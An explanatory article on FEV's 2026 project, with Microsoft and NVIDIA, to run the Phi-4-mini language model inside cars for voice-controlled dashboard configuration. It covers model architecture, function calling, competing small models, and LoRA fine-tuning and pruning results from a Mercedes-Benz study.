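# FEV and Microsoft's Small Language Model for Cars on NVIDIA Hardware

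## What FEV, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced in July 2026

On 9 July 2026 FEV, a German engineering company, announced that it was working with Microsoft to run a small language model inside cars, on computers made by the chip company NVIDIA. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. FEV chose Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-instruct. FEV's working example is a dashboard that changes on spoken command without a permanent internet connection. FEV (2026) presents the system both as a way to set up a car by voice and as a local backup for the larger models in data centres.

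FEV has sold engineering work to carmakers since 1978. The firm grew out of the work of the engineering professor Franz Pischinger, has its headquarters in Aachen, and employs about 5,600 people at more than 45 locations. Because FEV does not make cars itself, a carmaker would have to order the feature before drivers could buy it. The demonstration is therefore partly an advertisement, and FEV ends its release by offering itself as a development partner for every stage from choosing a use to preparing it for production.

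### The terms behind the announcement

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The calculation depends on the model's parameters, which are numbers set during training. Phi-4-mini has 3.8 billion of them. Running a trained model is called inference. A model of this type uses all its parameters to compute each new token, so a larger model needs more memory and either more time or a faster chip for each token.

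A model's size therefore determines where it can run. Large language models often have hundreds of billions of parameters and need specialized data-centre machines. A small language model, which here means one with up to a few billion parameters, can fit on a phone or a car's computer. But a small model holds less general knowledge and handles unusual requests less well, so developers tend to give it a narrow job and train it further on examples of that job.

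With a cloud model, the car sends a request over the network to a data centre and waits for the reply before acting. A local model runs on a computer inside the car, so it can still answer a driver in a tunnel or an underground garage. Carmakers have a reason to want either kind. Menzel and Kohl argue in *Small models, high quality*, an account of experiments by Google Cloud and BMW Group, that language models can connect everyday questions with vehicle functions in a dialogue, which traditional voice commands do poorly.

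FEV also uses two industry terms. The human-machine interface, or HMI, is the set of displays, controls and voice functions that people use to operate a car. A software-defined vehicle is a car in which software largely determines the functions, so the maker can change them after the sale. The dashboard example depends on both, because a language model would have little to change if fixed instruments and wiring determined what the driver sees.

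### What FEV says the system does

FEV says it wants people to be able to interact with the car by voice, text and gesture, without a permanent connection. In its demonstration, which it calls a dashboard configurator, a language model running in the car updates the dashboard in response to spoken commands. FEV mentions no gesture control in that example. Phi-4-mini-instruct takes in only text, so other programs, which FEV does not identify, have to turn speech into text and interpret camera images. FEV describes the overall design as "multimodal", meaning that it handles more than one kind of input, and says that the AI functions run as modular software services inside the vehicle.

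FEV is studying three areas under the cooperation: the dashboard, automated driving, and the monitoring of drivers and passengers. The release includes a demonstration only for the dashboard. It states in the present tense that generative AI improves the other two but gives no examples, so those statements don't amount to results.

FEV describes the local model as a backup for large cloud models, but it also plans to gradually supplement or replace cloud functions with models that run in the car, which it expects to lower server costs. A replacement would have to match the cloud model on every task it takes over, while a backup only has to be good enough for the minutes when the connection fails, and drivers might accept less from it. FEV has published no comparison between its model and a cloud model, so there is no way to tell which role the current version could fill.

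### Who contributes what

Microsoft supplies Phi-4-mini-instruct, the version of Phi-4-mini that it trained to follow instructions, and Microsoft Foundry, its platform for choosing, adapting and deploying models. FEV describes the model as being "in Microsoft Foundry" and powered by NVIDIA's in-car computer, which is confusing because Foundry is chiefly a cloud service and the project's purpose is to run the model in the car. FEV most likely obtained or adapted the model through Foundry and then moved it to the vehicle. That fits the later description of the work, but FEV does not say so explicitly.

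NVIDIA's contribution is its products. These include DRIVE AGX, a family of in-car computers, and NeMo, software for building and adapting language models. FEV used NeMo to curate synthetic data, which are training examples written by a program instead of collected from drivers. FEV also mentions NVIDIA's "AI model microservices", which are models packaged so that other software can call them, but does not say which ones it used or whether they run in the car.

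FEV did the rest of the work described in the release, fine-tuning the model (training it further for the task) and developing the dashboard configurator. The release describes no comparable engineering by Microsoft. Anyone can download Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, so FEV's use of it does not by itself show how closely the two companies work together. The better evidence of Microsoft's involvement is a statement in the release by Boris Scholl, one of its vice presidents of engineering. He says that FEV and Microsoft are together shaping the future of voice-driven interfaces in cars.

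No one from NVIDIA appears in the announcement. The headline describes FEV as collaborating with Microsoft on something "built on NVIDIA", and Scholl mentions only FEV and Microsoft. Thomas Hülshorst, who heads intelligent mobility and software at FEV, however, describes a collaboration with both Microsoft and NVIDIA. This is enough to call NVIDIA a supplier to the project, but it is unclear whether its engineers took part.

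FEV and Microsoft had worked together before. In 2019 FEV showed a data management and assessment system that ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and TaaS News' *FEV presents developments for sustainable mobility at Aachen Colloquium* (2019) described the exhibit as the result of a collaboration between them. That system used the computing power of a data centre, while the 2026 project runs Microsoft's model on a computer in the car.

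### The project's status since July

FEV says it completed the dashboard configurator in "just a few weeks" and that the configurator shows "strong real-time performance". In July, FEV was testing the results of the collaboration in demonstration vehicles, and it expected those results to be the basis for further customer projects and near-series applications later in 2026.

"Near-series" is a literal translation of a German engineering term for work that is close to series production but not yet in it. FEV therefore promised a version closer to production standards, not a car on sale in 2026. Even that promise was loose, since a result can be "the basis" for a project that has barely begun. It is also unclear how much of the system was in the demonstration vehicles. FEV writes of testing "the results of the collaboration", which may mean the dashboard configurator, part of it, or other work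 that the release does not describe.

By early December 2026 FEV's public news showed no follow-up. FEV lists its releases on its home page, and the headlines after July concern other matters:

- in August, a place for its consulting arm in a ranking by Forbes and Statista;
- in September, a preview of its exhibits at the Aachen Automotive Colloquium, a trade congress held from 5 to 7 October;
- in November, a robotics conference at its headquarters;
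- in December, its battery test centre in Sandersdorf-Brehna.

If the project surfaced again, it was most likely in the September item. FEV's summary of that item lists new developments in software and AI, electrification and humanoid robotics. A voice-controlled dashboard would fit under software and AI, but the summary mentions neither the dashboard nor Microsoft. FEV's *Advanced Robotics Conference 2026* (2026) announced the robotics conference on 19 November. The conference was about the industrial use of AI in machines that move and handle things. FEV's latest release, issued on 3 December, was about batteries.

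Five months without news is weak evidence either way. Engineering firms often work under confidentiality agreements, and a carmaker that had ordered the system would probably want to announce it itself. But FEV expected near-series applications this year, which ends in less than a month, and it has not publicly identified one.

### What FEV left out

The release contains no measurements. FEV calls the performance strong but does not give the model's accuracy, the delay between the end of a command and the change on the screen, or the memory the model takes up beside the car's other software. The closest thing to a technical result is FEV's statement that deployment on DRIVE AGX enables "further improvement in model performance". FEV presumably means speed, since faster hardware makes a finished model answer sooner but does not by itself make its answers better. It does not say what it compared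 the new speed with.

FEV also doesn't identify the generation of DRIVE AGX or the vehicle it used for its tests. NVIDIA offers two generations of DRIVE AGX for in-car assistants, Orin and Thor. They differ in computing power and in the methods they support for running a model with less memory, so speed and price could vary widely depending on the hardware used.

FEV discloses no sum of money or contract terms and names no carmaker as a customer. The phrase "further customer projects" could imply that a first customer already exists, but it could equally mean projects that follow the demonstration. The shortened German text that FEV (2026) distributed through the Austrian press service APA-OTS on 9 July lists "Joint Venture" among its keywords, next to the German word for cooperation. Neither the German nor the English text describes a jointly owned company, and the keyword is most likely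 just a filing category. The German text also omits the passage on the dashboard configurator and doesn't mention the demonstration at all.

Trade publications did little to fill these gaps. AutoTechInsight's *FEV partners with Microsoft on in-car AI using small language models*, published on 13 July, restated the main claims and noted that the content may be AI-assisted. Two days later, Autonomous Vehicle International printed the release almost word for word. All About Industries' *FEV and Microsoft Are Working on Multimodal Speech, Text, and Gesture Interactions* kept just as close to FEV's wording, but called the dashboard configurator a technology demonstrator, which is a fair description.

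Auto Innovations' *Embedded Generative AI for Software-Defined Vehicles* goes further than FEV's release. According to the article, all three companies are developing a platform together, FEV is responsible for architecture, validation and vehicle deployment, and the demonstration vehicles are used to check real-time operation under representative conditions. FEV's release defines the roles less firmly and does not mention test conditions. The division of labour is plausible, but the article is labelled "Adapted by AI" and cites no source beyond FEV, so the extra detail probably comes from the rewriting. Several outlets carried the story, but all of them depend on FEV's account of its own work.

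### FEV's earlier work on AI in cars

In September 2024, nearly two years before the announcement, FEV's software brand, FEV.io, was already promoting a voice assistant called CarAssistant, which used a large language model. In its sales slides, *Generative AI automotive solutions* (2024), FEV lists a pending German patent application for the system and promises that drivers will no longer need to know the right command words. In *Nachhaltigkeit in vielen Facetten* (2024), FEV also listed an AI-based voice assistant, most likely the same product, among the exhibits for that October's colloquium in Aachen.

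That assistant relied at least partly on the cloud. According to AEEmobility's *FEV*, the generative AI in FEV.io's assistant combined a personal profile of the driver, stored in the cloud, with live data from the vehicle and its surroundings. If the driver said "I'm tired", the system could play stimulating music or lower the cabin temperature. It also looked up the next rest area, set it as the destination and encouraged the driver to take a break there.

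The 2026 dashboard configurator has a simpler task than the older cloud-connected assistant, which had to infer a need from a remark that contained no command, then choose among several responses and look up a place on a map. The configurator changes the dashboard on request, which involves a limited set of possible answers and requires no map search or outside information. That makes it a sensible first task for a model with 3.8 billion parameters, but success at it would not show that a local model can do what the older assistant did.

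FEV was also working on other AI projects. In January 2025 FEV (2025) presented CogniSafe, a system that uses deep learning and computer vision to detect distraction and fatigue in drivers. Driver monitoring was one of the areas FEV and Microsoft were studying in July 2026, though FEV does not say whether CogniSafe is part of that work. FEV's engineers were also using an internal platform called the FEV GenAI Hub. FEV's *Generative AI accelerates homologation* (2025) describes how the platform speeds up analysis of the rules a vehicle must meet in each country before it can be sold there.

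The closest forerunner was published a year before the announcement, in the July 2025 issue of the engineering magazine *MTZ worldwide*. *AI in Automotive Engineering for Enhanced Products and Processes* (Heinen, Schäfers, Schaub and colleagues, 2025) presents the GenAI Hub together with Cube, FEV's framework for organizing AI projects, and describes three uses in detail. Two are engineering tasks, drafting requirements with AI and modelling complex propulsion systems. The third, using small language models to personalize the HMI in a car, is very nearly how FEV described its showcase in 2026.

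Despite the resemblance, the article and the 2026 release may describe separate projects. The article's abstract doesn't mention Phi-4-mini, Microsoft or NVIDIA, and the release doesn't refer to the article. The idea was also circulating more widely by then. Springer Professional lists a magazine issue from early 2026 with the cover story *Utilizing Small Language Models for In-Vehicle Tasks*, by Alexander Kugler, Muhammed Emin Baslak and Tobias Schäfer. A connection between FEV's two efforts would change how to interpret the claim of "just a few weeks". If FEV started from nothing, a working demonstration in that time suggests that the tools have become easy to use. If it adapted software and training examples it already had from 2025, the few weeks cover only the last part of a longer effort, and a carmaker starting from scratch would probably need longer.

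## Which in-car tasks the chosen model can do

Phi-4-mini-instruct suits one of the three uses FEV is studying, configuring the car by voice, but it needs another program to turn the speech into text. Driver monitoring and automated driving both start from camera images, so they need a different model or a lot of extra software. When FEV describes the benefits for these two uses, it credits "multimodal" or "embedded" generative AI in general and does not mention Phi-4-mini.

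### What each use demands

FEV is interested in automated driving at Levels 3 to 5 on the 0-to-5 scale from SAE International, an engineering association. Up to Level 2, the car may steer and brake, but the driver must always watch the road. At Level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and the driver can look away but must take over on request. A Level 4 car needs no driver on standby because it can bring itself to a safe stop if something goes wrong, but it works only within set limits, such as one city, while a Level 5 car has no such limits.

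Automated driving software processes a constant stream of images from several cameras, usually along with radar or laser measurements. FEV expects generative AI to improve the recognition of objects, traffic situations and driving paths, above all in busy cities and rare situations. The software has to update its interpretation of the scene many times a second. If a model took one second to recognize a child in the road, a car at 50 km/h would travel about 14 metres, or three car lengths, in that time. A mistake can kill someone, and at Level 4 there may be nobody in the car to correct it.

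Monitoring also needs video, this time from a camera pointed at the driver or the cabin. FEV wants to detect fatigue, distraction and unusual behaviour. Fatigue builds up over minutes, but distraction leaves little time to react, since a driver who looks at a phone for two seconds at 130 km/h travels 72 metres. The system must catch drivers who are falling asleep without repeatedly warning alert drivers, who would learn to ignore it or switch it off. FEV also argues that local AI would make monitoring more robust, as a backup to cloud systems. That argument is weaker here than for voice control, because camera-based driver monitoring normally runs inside the car already.

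For voice configuration, the input is the driver's sentence, a list of what the car can change and perhaps the current settings. FEV mentions the dashboard and individual vehicle profiles as things to configure. A reply within a second or two would probably feel fast enough, although a driver who has noticed no change by then may repeat the command. Most mistakes are only annoying, such as showing the tyre pressures when the driver wanted the map. A mistake becomes a safety problem if it hides the speed or a warning light, or if the driver stares at the screen to work out what happened. A carmaker can stop the model from hiding a warning light by giving it no control over such items.

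### Phi-4-mini's design

Microsoft's *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with 3.8 billion parameters in 32 layers. The model represents each token as a list of 3,072 numbers, which every layer adjusts using information from earlier tokens. The layers have to run one after another, so each adds a little delay to every token. In a car, the total number of parameters matters more because they take up memory.

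Attention is the part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens. The layer computes a query, a key and a value for each token, each of which is a list of numbers. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens, and the better a key matches, the more of that token's value it mixes in. Each layer does this in parallel in many units called heads. The software keeps the keys and values in memory to avoid recomputing them. Phi-4-mini has 24 query heads that share 8 sets of keys and values, which cuts this memory to a third of what 24 separate sets would need. The saving helps in a car because the model has to process the list of available functions along with the driver's command.

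The model can process up to 128,000 tokens at once, roughly the length of a novel, but a dashboard needs far less. If the description of one vehicle function took 100 tokens, 50 functions would take 5,000, leaving ample room for the current settings and the recent conversation. Using the whole context in a car would also be impractical, because the stored keys and values alone would take up about 17 gigabytes at 16 bits per number.

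Phi-4-mini's vocabulary of 200,064 tokens is more relevant. A larger vocabulary contains more whole words from more languages, so the model can process a German sentence in fewer tokens and less time. The disadvantage is that each token needs its own 3,072 parameters, so the table that stores them has about 615 million, or a sixth of the model's total. Microsoft uses the same table for input and output, which avoids storing a second one.

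The model performs better in some languages than others, despite its large vocabulary. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Phi-4-mini scored 67.3%, but only 49.3% on a multilingual version. Its predecessor, Phi-3.5-mini, and Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5-3B both did better on the multilingual test. In the model's public description, *Phi-4-mini-instruct*, Microsoft lists 23 supported languages but warns that the training text was mainly English and that the model will work less well in other languages. The gap may be smaller for dashboard commands, which require little general knowledge. But FEV is a German company, and its German customers would learn little from results in English.

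### Turning a command into a function call

The most important addition for dashboard use was training data for function calling. In a function call, the model outputs the name of a vehicle function and its settings in a structured format, and other software carries out the call. When Microsoft released Phi-4-mini, it presented function calling as a long-awaited feature. The technical report describes the new training data as far larger and more varied than before but doesn't give an amount.

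To use the feature, a developer lists functions in the prompt in JSON, a common text format for structured data. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description and the settings the function accepts. Microsoft's example is a weather service that accepts the name of a city. A carmaker could define a function that places an item on the dashboard, with one setting for the item and another for its position. If the driver says "put the range on the left", the model should produce the name of that function with the settings "range" and "left".

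When Phi-4-mini came out, at least two smaller models were better at function calling. The *Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard* (BFCL) tests whether a model picks the right function and fills in the right values. In Microsoft's own comparison, Phi-4-mini scored 70.3%, up from 66.1% for Phi-3.5-mini, while Qwen2.5-3B scored 74.2% and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B scored 78.6%. Phi-4-mini's strength was mathematics, which is little help when a driver wants to change the dashboard. It scored 88.6% on a set of school word problems, compared with 80.6% for Qwen2.5-3B and 75.6% for Llama-3.2-3B.

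These scores are for models that have not been fine-tuned, whereas FEV fine-tuned its version. Fine-tuning on a few dozen known functions could easily matter more than a gap of four to eight points on a general test. Still, FEV cannot have picked Phi-4-mini for its published function-calling score.

Microsoft's testers also found that the model sometimes invents function names. The car software that receives the call can reject any name that isn't on its list, so the car should refuse the command rather than do something strange. A valid function with the wrong setting is harder to catch because the call looks correct.

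### Adding speech and images

FEV can add the speech and images its design requires either by putting separate speech and vision models in front of Phi-4-mini or by switching to Phi-4-Multimodal, a related Microsoft model that accepts text, images and sound.

With separate models, a speech recognizer transcribes the driver's speech and Phi-4-mini processes the transcript. For gestures, a vision model would convert camera images into short labels such as "points at the left display". Engineers can test and replace each model independently, and a carmaker can keep its existing speech recognizer. FEV most likely uses separate models, since its modular software services fit this design and it names Phi-4-mini rather than the multimodal version.

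This setup limits Phi-4-mini to what the other models pass on. Microsoft's *Phi-4-multimodal-instruct* explains that the language model in such a chain cannot directly observe background noise, tell that several people are speaking, or match sound with images. If a driver points at a gauge and says "make that bigger", the transcript does not identify the gauge. Another program has to match the gesture with the word "that" by time and insert the gauge's name into the text.

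Phi-4-Multimodal avoids the transcript. It keeps Phi-4-mini unchanged at its centre and adds parts that convert sound and images into the same kind of number lists that represent text tokens. An encoder extracts the useful features of a sound or image, and a projector, which is a small two-layer network, converts them to lists of 3,072 numbers. Microsoft also added LoRA modules, which are small trained matrices that work alongside the original ones. The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* gives these sizes:

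- image encoder and projector, 440 million parameters
- LoRA module for images, 370 million
- audio encoder and projector, 460 million
- LoRA module for speech and audio, 460 million

These parts add about 1.7 billion parameters, bringing the total to 5.6 billion. The LoRA modules let Microsoft leave the original model unchanged. For example, a large matrix in the model might contain 3,072 by 3,072 numbers, or about 9.4 million. The speech module keeps these fixed and adds the product of two narrower matrices, one 3,072 by 320 and the other 320 by 3,072, so only about 2 million new numbers need training. When the input is only text, the software can leave the modules out, and the model then behaves exactly like Phi-4-mini.

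Speech takes up little space in the context. The audio encoder produces one token for every 80 milliseconds, so a four-second command becomes 50 tokens. For a voice-controlled dashboard without gestures, an engineer could remove the image parts, leaving about 4.7 billion parameters. That is nearly the same size as Phi-4-mini and NVIDIA's 1-billion-parameter speech recognizer, Canary, which together have 4.8 billion.

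Phi-4-Multimodal and Canary are also close in accuracy, getting an average of 6.1% and 6.5% of words wrong across a group of English test sets. Recording conditions made a much bigger difference than the choice of model. Phi-4-Multimodal got 1.7% of words wrong on clear audiobook readings but 11.7% on recordings of meetings. Microsoft did not report a test on speech recorded in cars, where tyre noise, music and passengers would probably raise the error rate.

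Separate models for speech recognition and text can cover more languages than Phi-4-Multimodal alone. Phi-4-Multimodal understands speech in eight languages, including English, German, French and Chinese, but Microsoft lists only English for images. Phi-4-mini can read another fifteen languages, among them Polish, Dutch, Swedish and Korean, if a separate recognizer supplies the text. A carmaker that sells across Europe would soon need to support speech in more than eight languages.

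Both models produce only text, so a car that answers aloud needs another program for speech output. FEV says it is also working on two-way communication between people and the car, which would require such a program for every language offered.

### Which uses the model can serve

Paired with a speech recognizer, Phi-4-mini can do everything that voice configuration requires of a language model. The inputs fit easily, function calling is the right form of output, and other software can limit the damage from mistakes. This doesn't show how accurate FEV's version is, but there is no obvious reason the approach shouldn't work.

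Phi-4-mini could play only a minor role in driver monitoring. A vision program could send it a line of text such as "eyes closed for two seconds", but the vision program would already have done the difficult part, and a simple rule could sound the alarm faster and more predictably. The language model might help afterwards, for instance by suggesting a break in a natural way or explaining the alarm to a driver who asks. Phi-4-Multimodal could process the camera images directly, but Microsoft reports no test on drivers' faces, and a dedicated vision system is the more sensible choice.

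Neither Phi-4-mini nor Phi-4-Multimodal can handle automated driving. Phi-4-Multimodal accepts several images at once, but it is poor at spatial reasoning. Microsoft reports that it scored 69.4% on a test of which of two marked points in a picture is nearer to the camera, where guessing would score about 50%. That error rate is too high for judging the distance to a pedestrian. Microsoft also advises developers to assess whether Phi-4-mini is suitable for uses where unreliable output could cause harm.

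NVIDIA's Alpamayo is a model built for driving. The first open version, released in January 2026, had about 10 billion parameters. It takes video from the car's cameras and produces a path for the car to follow, with a written explanation of the choice. Phi-4-mini can't take video as input and isn't designed to output a path. At most, it could describe the driving software's decisions to passengers.

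Most of the work remains even with a purpose-built model. Potter reports in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that Mercedes-Benz is extending its work with Alpamayo towards Levels 3 and 4, and that Volvo Cars is adopting it for future vehicles. The ride-hailing company Bolt plans to use Alpamayo in at least 25,000 Lucid cars capable of Level 4, starting with data collection in Madrid in 2027 if regulators agree. In October 2026, none of the European projects Potter describes was running as a full commercial service. FEV's dashboard experience will be of little help if it wants to contribute at Levels 3 and 4.

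### Other small models available in late 2026

Microsoft created the Phi family so that developers could run AI on a device without the cloud. Phi-4-mini dates from February 2025, 17 months before FEV announced the project. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft open-sources multimodal reasoning model with 15B parameters* (2026) describes a newer Phi model that can interpret images such as scientific charts. At 15 billion parameters, that model is about four times as large as Phi-4-mini, which makes it a poor fit for a car's onboard computer.

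Microsoft's more relevant new model isn't a Phi at all. In November 2026 the company released Aion Instruct, which has 2.3 billion parameters. According to Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model*, it replaces Phi-4-mini as the built-in model of Microsoft's Edge browser. Al-Joundi (2026), in *Microsoft Aion Instruct*, sets out a similar change in Windows, where it will take over from Phi Silica, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. These are the three small Microsoft models that an engineer would now compare:

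| | Phi-4-mini-instruct | Phi-4-multimodal-instruct | Aion Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3.8 billion | 5.6 billion | 2.3 billion |
| Inputs | Text | Text, images, audio | Text |
| Languages | 23 | 23 for text, 8 for speech, English for images | 8 |
| Context in tokens | 128,000 | 128,000 | About 32,000 |
| Function calling | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Licence | MIT | MIT | MIT |

The MIT licence allows a company to use, change and sell the software without paying for it. However, NVIDIA's hosted trial version of the model, *phi-4-mini-instruct*, comes with NVIDIA's own terms in addition to Microsoft's licence.

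Aion looks like a good match for the dashboard. Local Model Watch's *「Aion-1.0-Instruct-2.3B」2.3Bのテキスト生成モデル* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's results, in which Aion scored 83.9% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Microsoft had reported 70.1% for Phi-4-mini. On MMLU, a knowledge test, Aion scored lower than Phi-4-mini, at 55.2% against 67.3%. Microsoft may have run the tests differently for the two models, so the exact gaps mean little, but the pattern suits a dashboard, where following instructions matters more than knowing facts. The drawback is that Aion supports only eight languages, and only about 6% of its training data was multilingual.

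Alibaba and Google also offer strong candidates. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B is smaller than Aion and can take in about 262,000 tokens. An outside developer adapted it to produce structured function calls, much as FEV had to do with Phi-4-mini, and named the result *Uraion Agent Small*. Google's Gemma 3n, from 2025, accepts text, images and sound, and its versions need about as much memory as ordinary models with 2 or 4 billion parameters. Google also makes FunctionGemma, which has only 270 million parameters and is built specifically to turn commands into function calls after fine-tuning. It is one-fourteenth the size of Phi-4-mini but might be enough for a dashboard with a short list of functions, so it would be worth testing before anything larger.

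Liquid AI, an American company that specializes in models for small devices, offers LFM2 in sizes starting at 350 million parameters. The text models support eight languages and function calling. But the licence allows free commercial use only for companies with less than $10 million in annual revenue, so nearly any carmaker would have to negotiate a price.

NVIDIA has its own model family, Nemotron, which would seem a natural choice for an NVIDIA computer. Nemotron Nano 9B v2, from August 2025, reads text and supports function calling, but its 9 billion parameters make it more than twice the size of Phi-4-mini. Working with Microsoft did not by itself rule out Nemotron, because Microsoft added Nemotron models to Foundry in March 2026, four months before FEV's announcement.

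FEV has not explained why it chose Phi-4-mini. The model has a permissive licence, covers many languages and comes from FEV's partner, and those are reasonable grounds for using it in a demonstration. A carmaker starting a production project now should compare it with Aion, Qwen3.5-2B and FunctionGemma, using the carmaker's own commands in every language it plans to offer.

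## Training the model on vehicle commands

FEV fine-tuned Phi-4-mini-instruct on synthetic data, which it curated with NVIDIA's NeMo software. FEV doesn't say how many examples it used, in which languages, or whether it used LoRA or retrained the whole model. Other projects better show what such training can achieve. In the closest, Mercedes-Benz researchers trained an older Phi model to control functions such as seat heating and lighting. Another appears to be FEV's own.

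### Synthetic data and NeMo

A carmaker that invents a new dashboard function has no recordings of drivers asking for it. Engineers therefore give a list of the car's functions to a large language model, called the teacher. The teacher writes thousands of commands, each with the matching function call, and engineers train the small model on these pairs. Microsoft's *Scene understanding using vision language models* describes a similar arrangement for vehicle cameras, in which a teacher such as GPT-4o labels driving scenes and a Phi-4 model learns from the labels.

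FEV has not named its teacher model, and its press releases differ on what NeMo did. In the English and German versions, FEV says it curated the synthetic data with NeMo, but in the Chinese version, FEV (2026) says NeMo generated the data. Both could be true, because NVIDIA lists synthetic data generation among the features of NeMo Curator, the part of NeMo that prepares training data. In either case, some language model must have written the sentences, and its quality limits what Phi-4-mini could learn from them.

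A typical NeMo Curator pipeline loads the text, cleans it, filters out poor examples and removes duplicates, but engineers can choose the stages and configure each one separately. NVIDIA provides more than 30 filters based on simple rules, along with trained classifiers that sort text by quality, subject and safety. The software looks for duplicates in three ways. An exact search finds identical texts. A fuzzy search finds near-copies by converting each text to a short list of numbers that is mostly the same for texts with similar wording. A semantic search compares meanings, so it can also match sentences that share few words.

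NVIDIA built these tools for enormous collections and advertises their speed on 8 terabytes of text. A set of 25,000 short commands takes up a few megabytes, so FEV had little use for the speed. The settings matter more, because a strict duplicate filter could remove examples the model needs. "Put the range on the left" and "put the range on the right" differ by one word and have similar meanings, but they need different function calls. It would be safer to compare only examples that have the same correct call, and to keep enough paraphrases of each.

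### One command and its variants

Suppose the dashboard has a function called `place_item`, which accepts an item (range, map, tyre pressure or music) and a position (left, centre or right). A second function, `reply`, lets the model answer the driver in words. A small part of the training data might look like this:

| Command | Correct output |
|---|---|
| Put the range on the left | `place_item(item="range", position="left")` |
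| Left side, remaining range please | The same call |
| Can you show how far I can still drive, over on the left? | The same call |
| I want the kilometres I've got left on the left | The same call |
| Put that on the left | `reply("What should I put on the left?")` |
| Put the range on the back window | `reply("I can only show it on the dashboard.")` |

The paraphrases teach the model that different words can lead to the same call. The last is the hardest because it uses "left" in two senses, and a teacher may rarely write such a sentence unless an engineer asks for it.

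"Put that on the left" is ambiguous only when nothing before it explains "that". If the driver has just asked about the range, the model should call `place_item`. Training examples therefore have to include the earlier conversation, or the model will learn to ask for clarification every time. A request to put something on the back window can't be carried out because the function has no such position. A model trained without examples of refusals will probably choose the nearest permitted position, such as the centre of the dashboard.

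Small models have trouble with this kind of task before fine-tuning. According to *Small Language Models for Tool Calling Are Better Than You Think*, a summary of a PyCon DE talk, typical mistakes in models with under 4 billion parameters are leaving out settings and choosing the wrong function.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning

During fine-tuning, the model reads a command and assigns a probability to each token of the correct output. The training software turns these probabilities into a single number, the loss:

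L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the command with its function list, and yₜ is the token at position t of the correct output. If the model gives the token "left" a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At 0.99 it adds only 0.01. The software then changes the parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this for thousands of examples.

Full fine-tuning changes every parameter. For a model with 3.8 billion of them, a common setup needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the parameters themselves, their gradients and the optimizer's running averages. That comes to about 61 gigabytes, before counting the memory for the text being processed. LoRA, which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, needs much less because it trains only a small correction to each original matrix W:

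W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A

If W is a d × k matrix, B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is the rank. α sets the strength of the correction. The speech module of Phi-4-Multimodal has a rank of 320. For a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix, B and A would together contain about 2 million numbers at that rank, but only about 590,000 at a rank of 96. Training normally starts with B full of zeros, so the model at first behaves exactly as it did before.

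The low rank also limits what LoRA can change, since B × A can alter the matrix in at most r independent directions. Choosing among a few dozen vehicle functions probably doesn't need more than that. Menzel and Kohl say LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning, though they publish no comparison. After training, an engineer can add the correction to W permanently, so that the model runs at its original speed, or keep it separate and load a different correction for each task.

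### The Mercedes-Benz experiment

In *Optimizing Small Language Models for In-Vehicle Function-Calling* (2025), Sowti Khiabani, Atif and colleagues compared both methods on vehicle commands. They started from Phi-3 mini, which, like Phi-4-mini, has 3.8 billion parameters and 32 layers. They wanted it to run on the ordinary processor of a head unit, the computer behind a car's central screen, without an AI accelerator.

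A large language model wrote 25,000 commands with correct responses, spread evenly over the vehicle functions. In one, the driver asks for a warm seat and a lighting scheme called Malibu Sunset before getting in. The correct response sets the front left seat heating to 3, selects the scheme and adds a short message to the driver. To make the data sound natural, the researchers gave the model examples based on common questions from users. They then removed duplicates. They also added 500 requests that the car can't fulfil, such as teleporting to Hawaii, each with a polite refusal. These requests make up only 2% of the data.

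The researchers then added eight new tokens to the model's vocabulary, each of which stands for one function. The model can generate a single token faster than a name such as `set_ambient_light_color_program`, which takes several tokens and which it could misspell. However, the model has to learn the meaning of each new token in training, whereas with Phi-4-mini's standard function calling, an engineer can try out a new function by adding it to the list in the prompt.

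To make the model smaller, the researchers pruned it, which means that they removed the parts that seemed to contribute least. They began with whole layers. If a token's list of numbers is almost the same before and after a block of layers, the block isn't doing much. They measured the change across a block of n layers as an angle:

d(hᵢ, hᵢ₊ₙ) = arccos( hᵢ · hᵢ₊ₙ / (‖hᵢ‖ ‖hᵢ₊ₙ‖) )

The letter h stands for the list of numbers at a given layer, and a small angle means a small change. For blocks of eight layers, the angle was smallest between layers 21 and 29. Cutting that block left 24 layers and 2.8 billion parameters. To make an even smaller version, the researchers removed the attention heads and other units that responded most weakly to sample text. This shortened the lists from 3,072 numbers to 2,688 and left 1.8 billion parameters.

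Pruning damages a model's ability to write coherent sentences. The researchers trained the 2.8-billion-parameter version for 5,000 steps on general web text, which restored its grammar, but they judged that it had lost almost all its factual knowledge. They continued for another 45,000 steps on 15 billion tokens of educational text, then trained it on a general set of instructions and answers. The average score over five general tests barely changed, from 0.51 after the short retraining to 0.50 after the whole programme, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 0.65 to 0.56. The researchers still preferred the longer training because the answers seemed noticeably better when they talked to the model.

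The researchers then trained the model on vehicle commands. With LoRA, they used a rank of 96 and went through the data twice. With full fine-tuning, they feared that the model would memorize the examples, so they went through the data once and used a tenth of the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. They measured exact-match accuracy, the share of test commands for which the model gets the function and all its settings right. The accuracy, speed and MMLU figures are all for models stored with 4 bits per parameter.

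| | Original size | Layers removed | Also narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 3.8 billion | 2.8 billion | 1.8 billion |
| Exact-match accuracy, LoRA | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Exact-match accuracy, full fine-tuning | Not reported | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| MMLU after LoRA | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Tokens per second | 6.76 | 9.44 | 11.02 |

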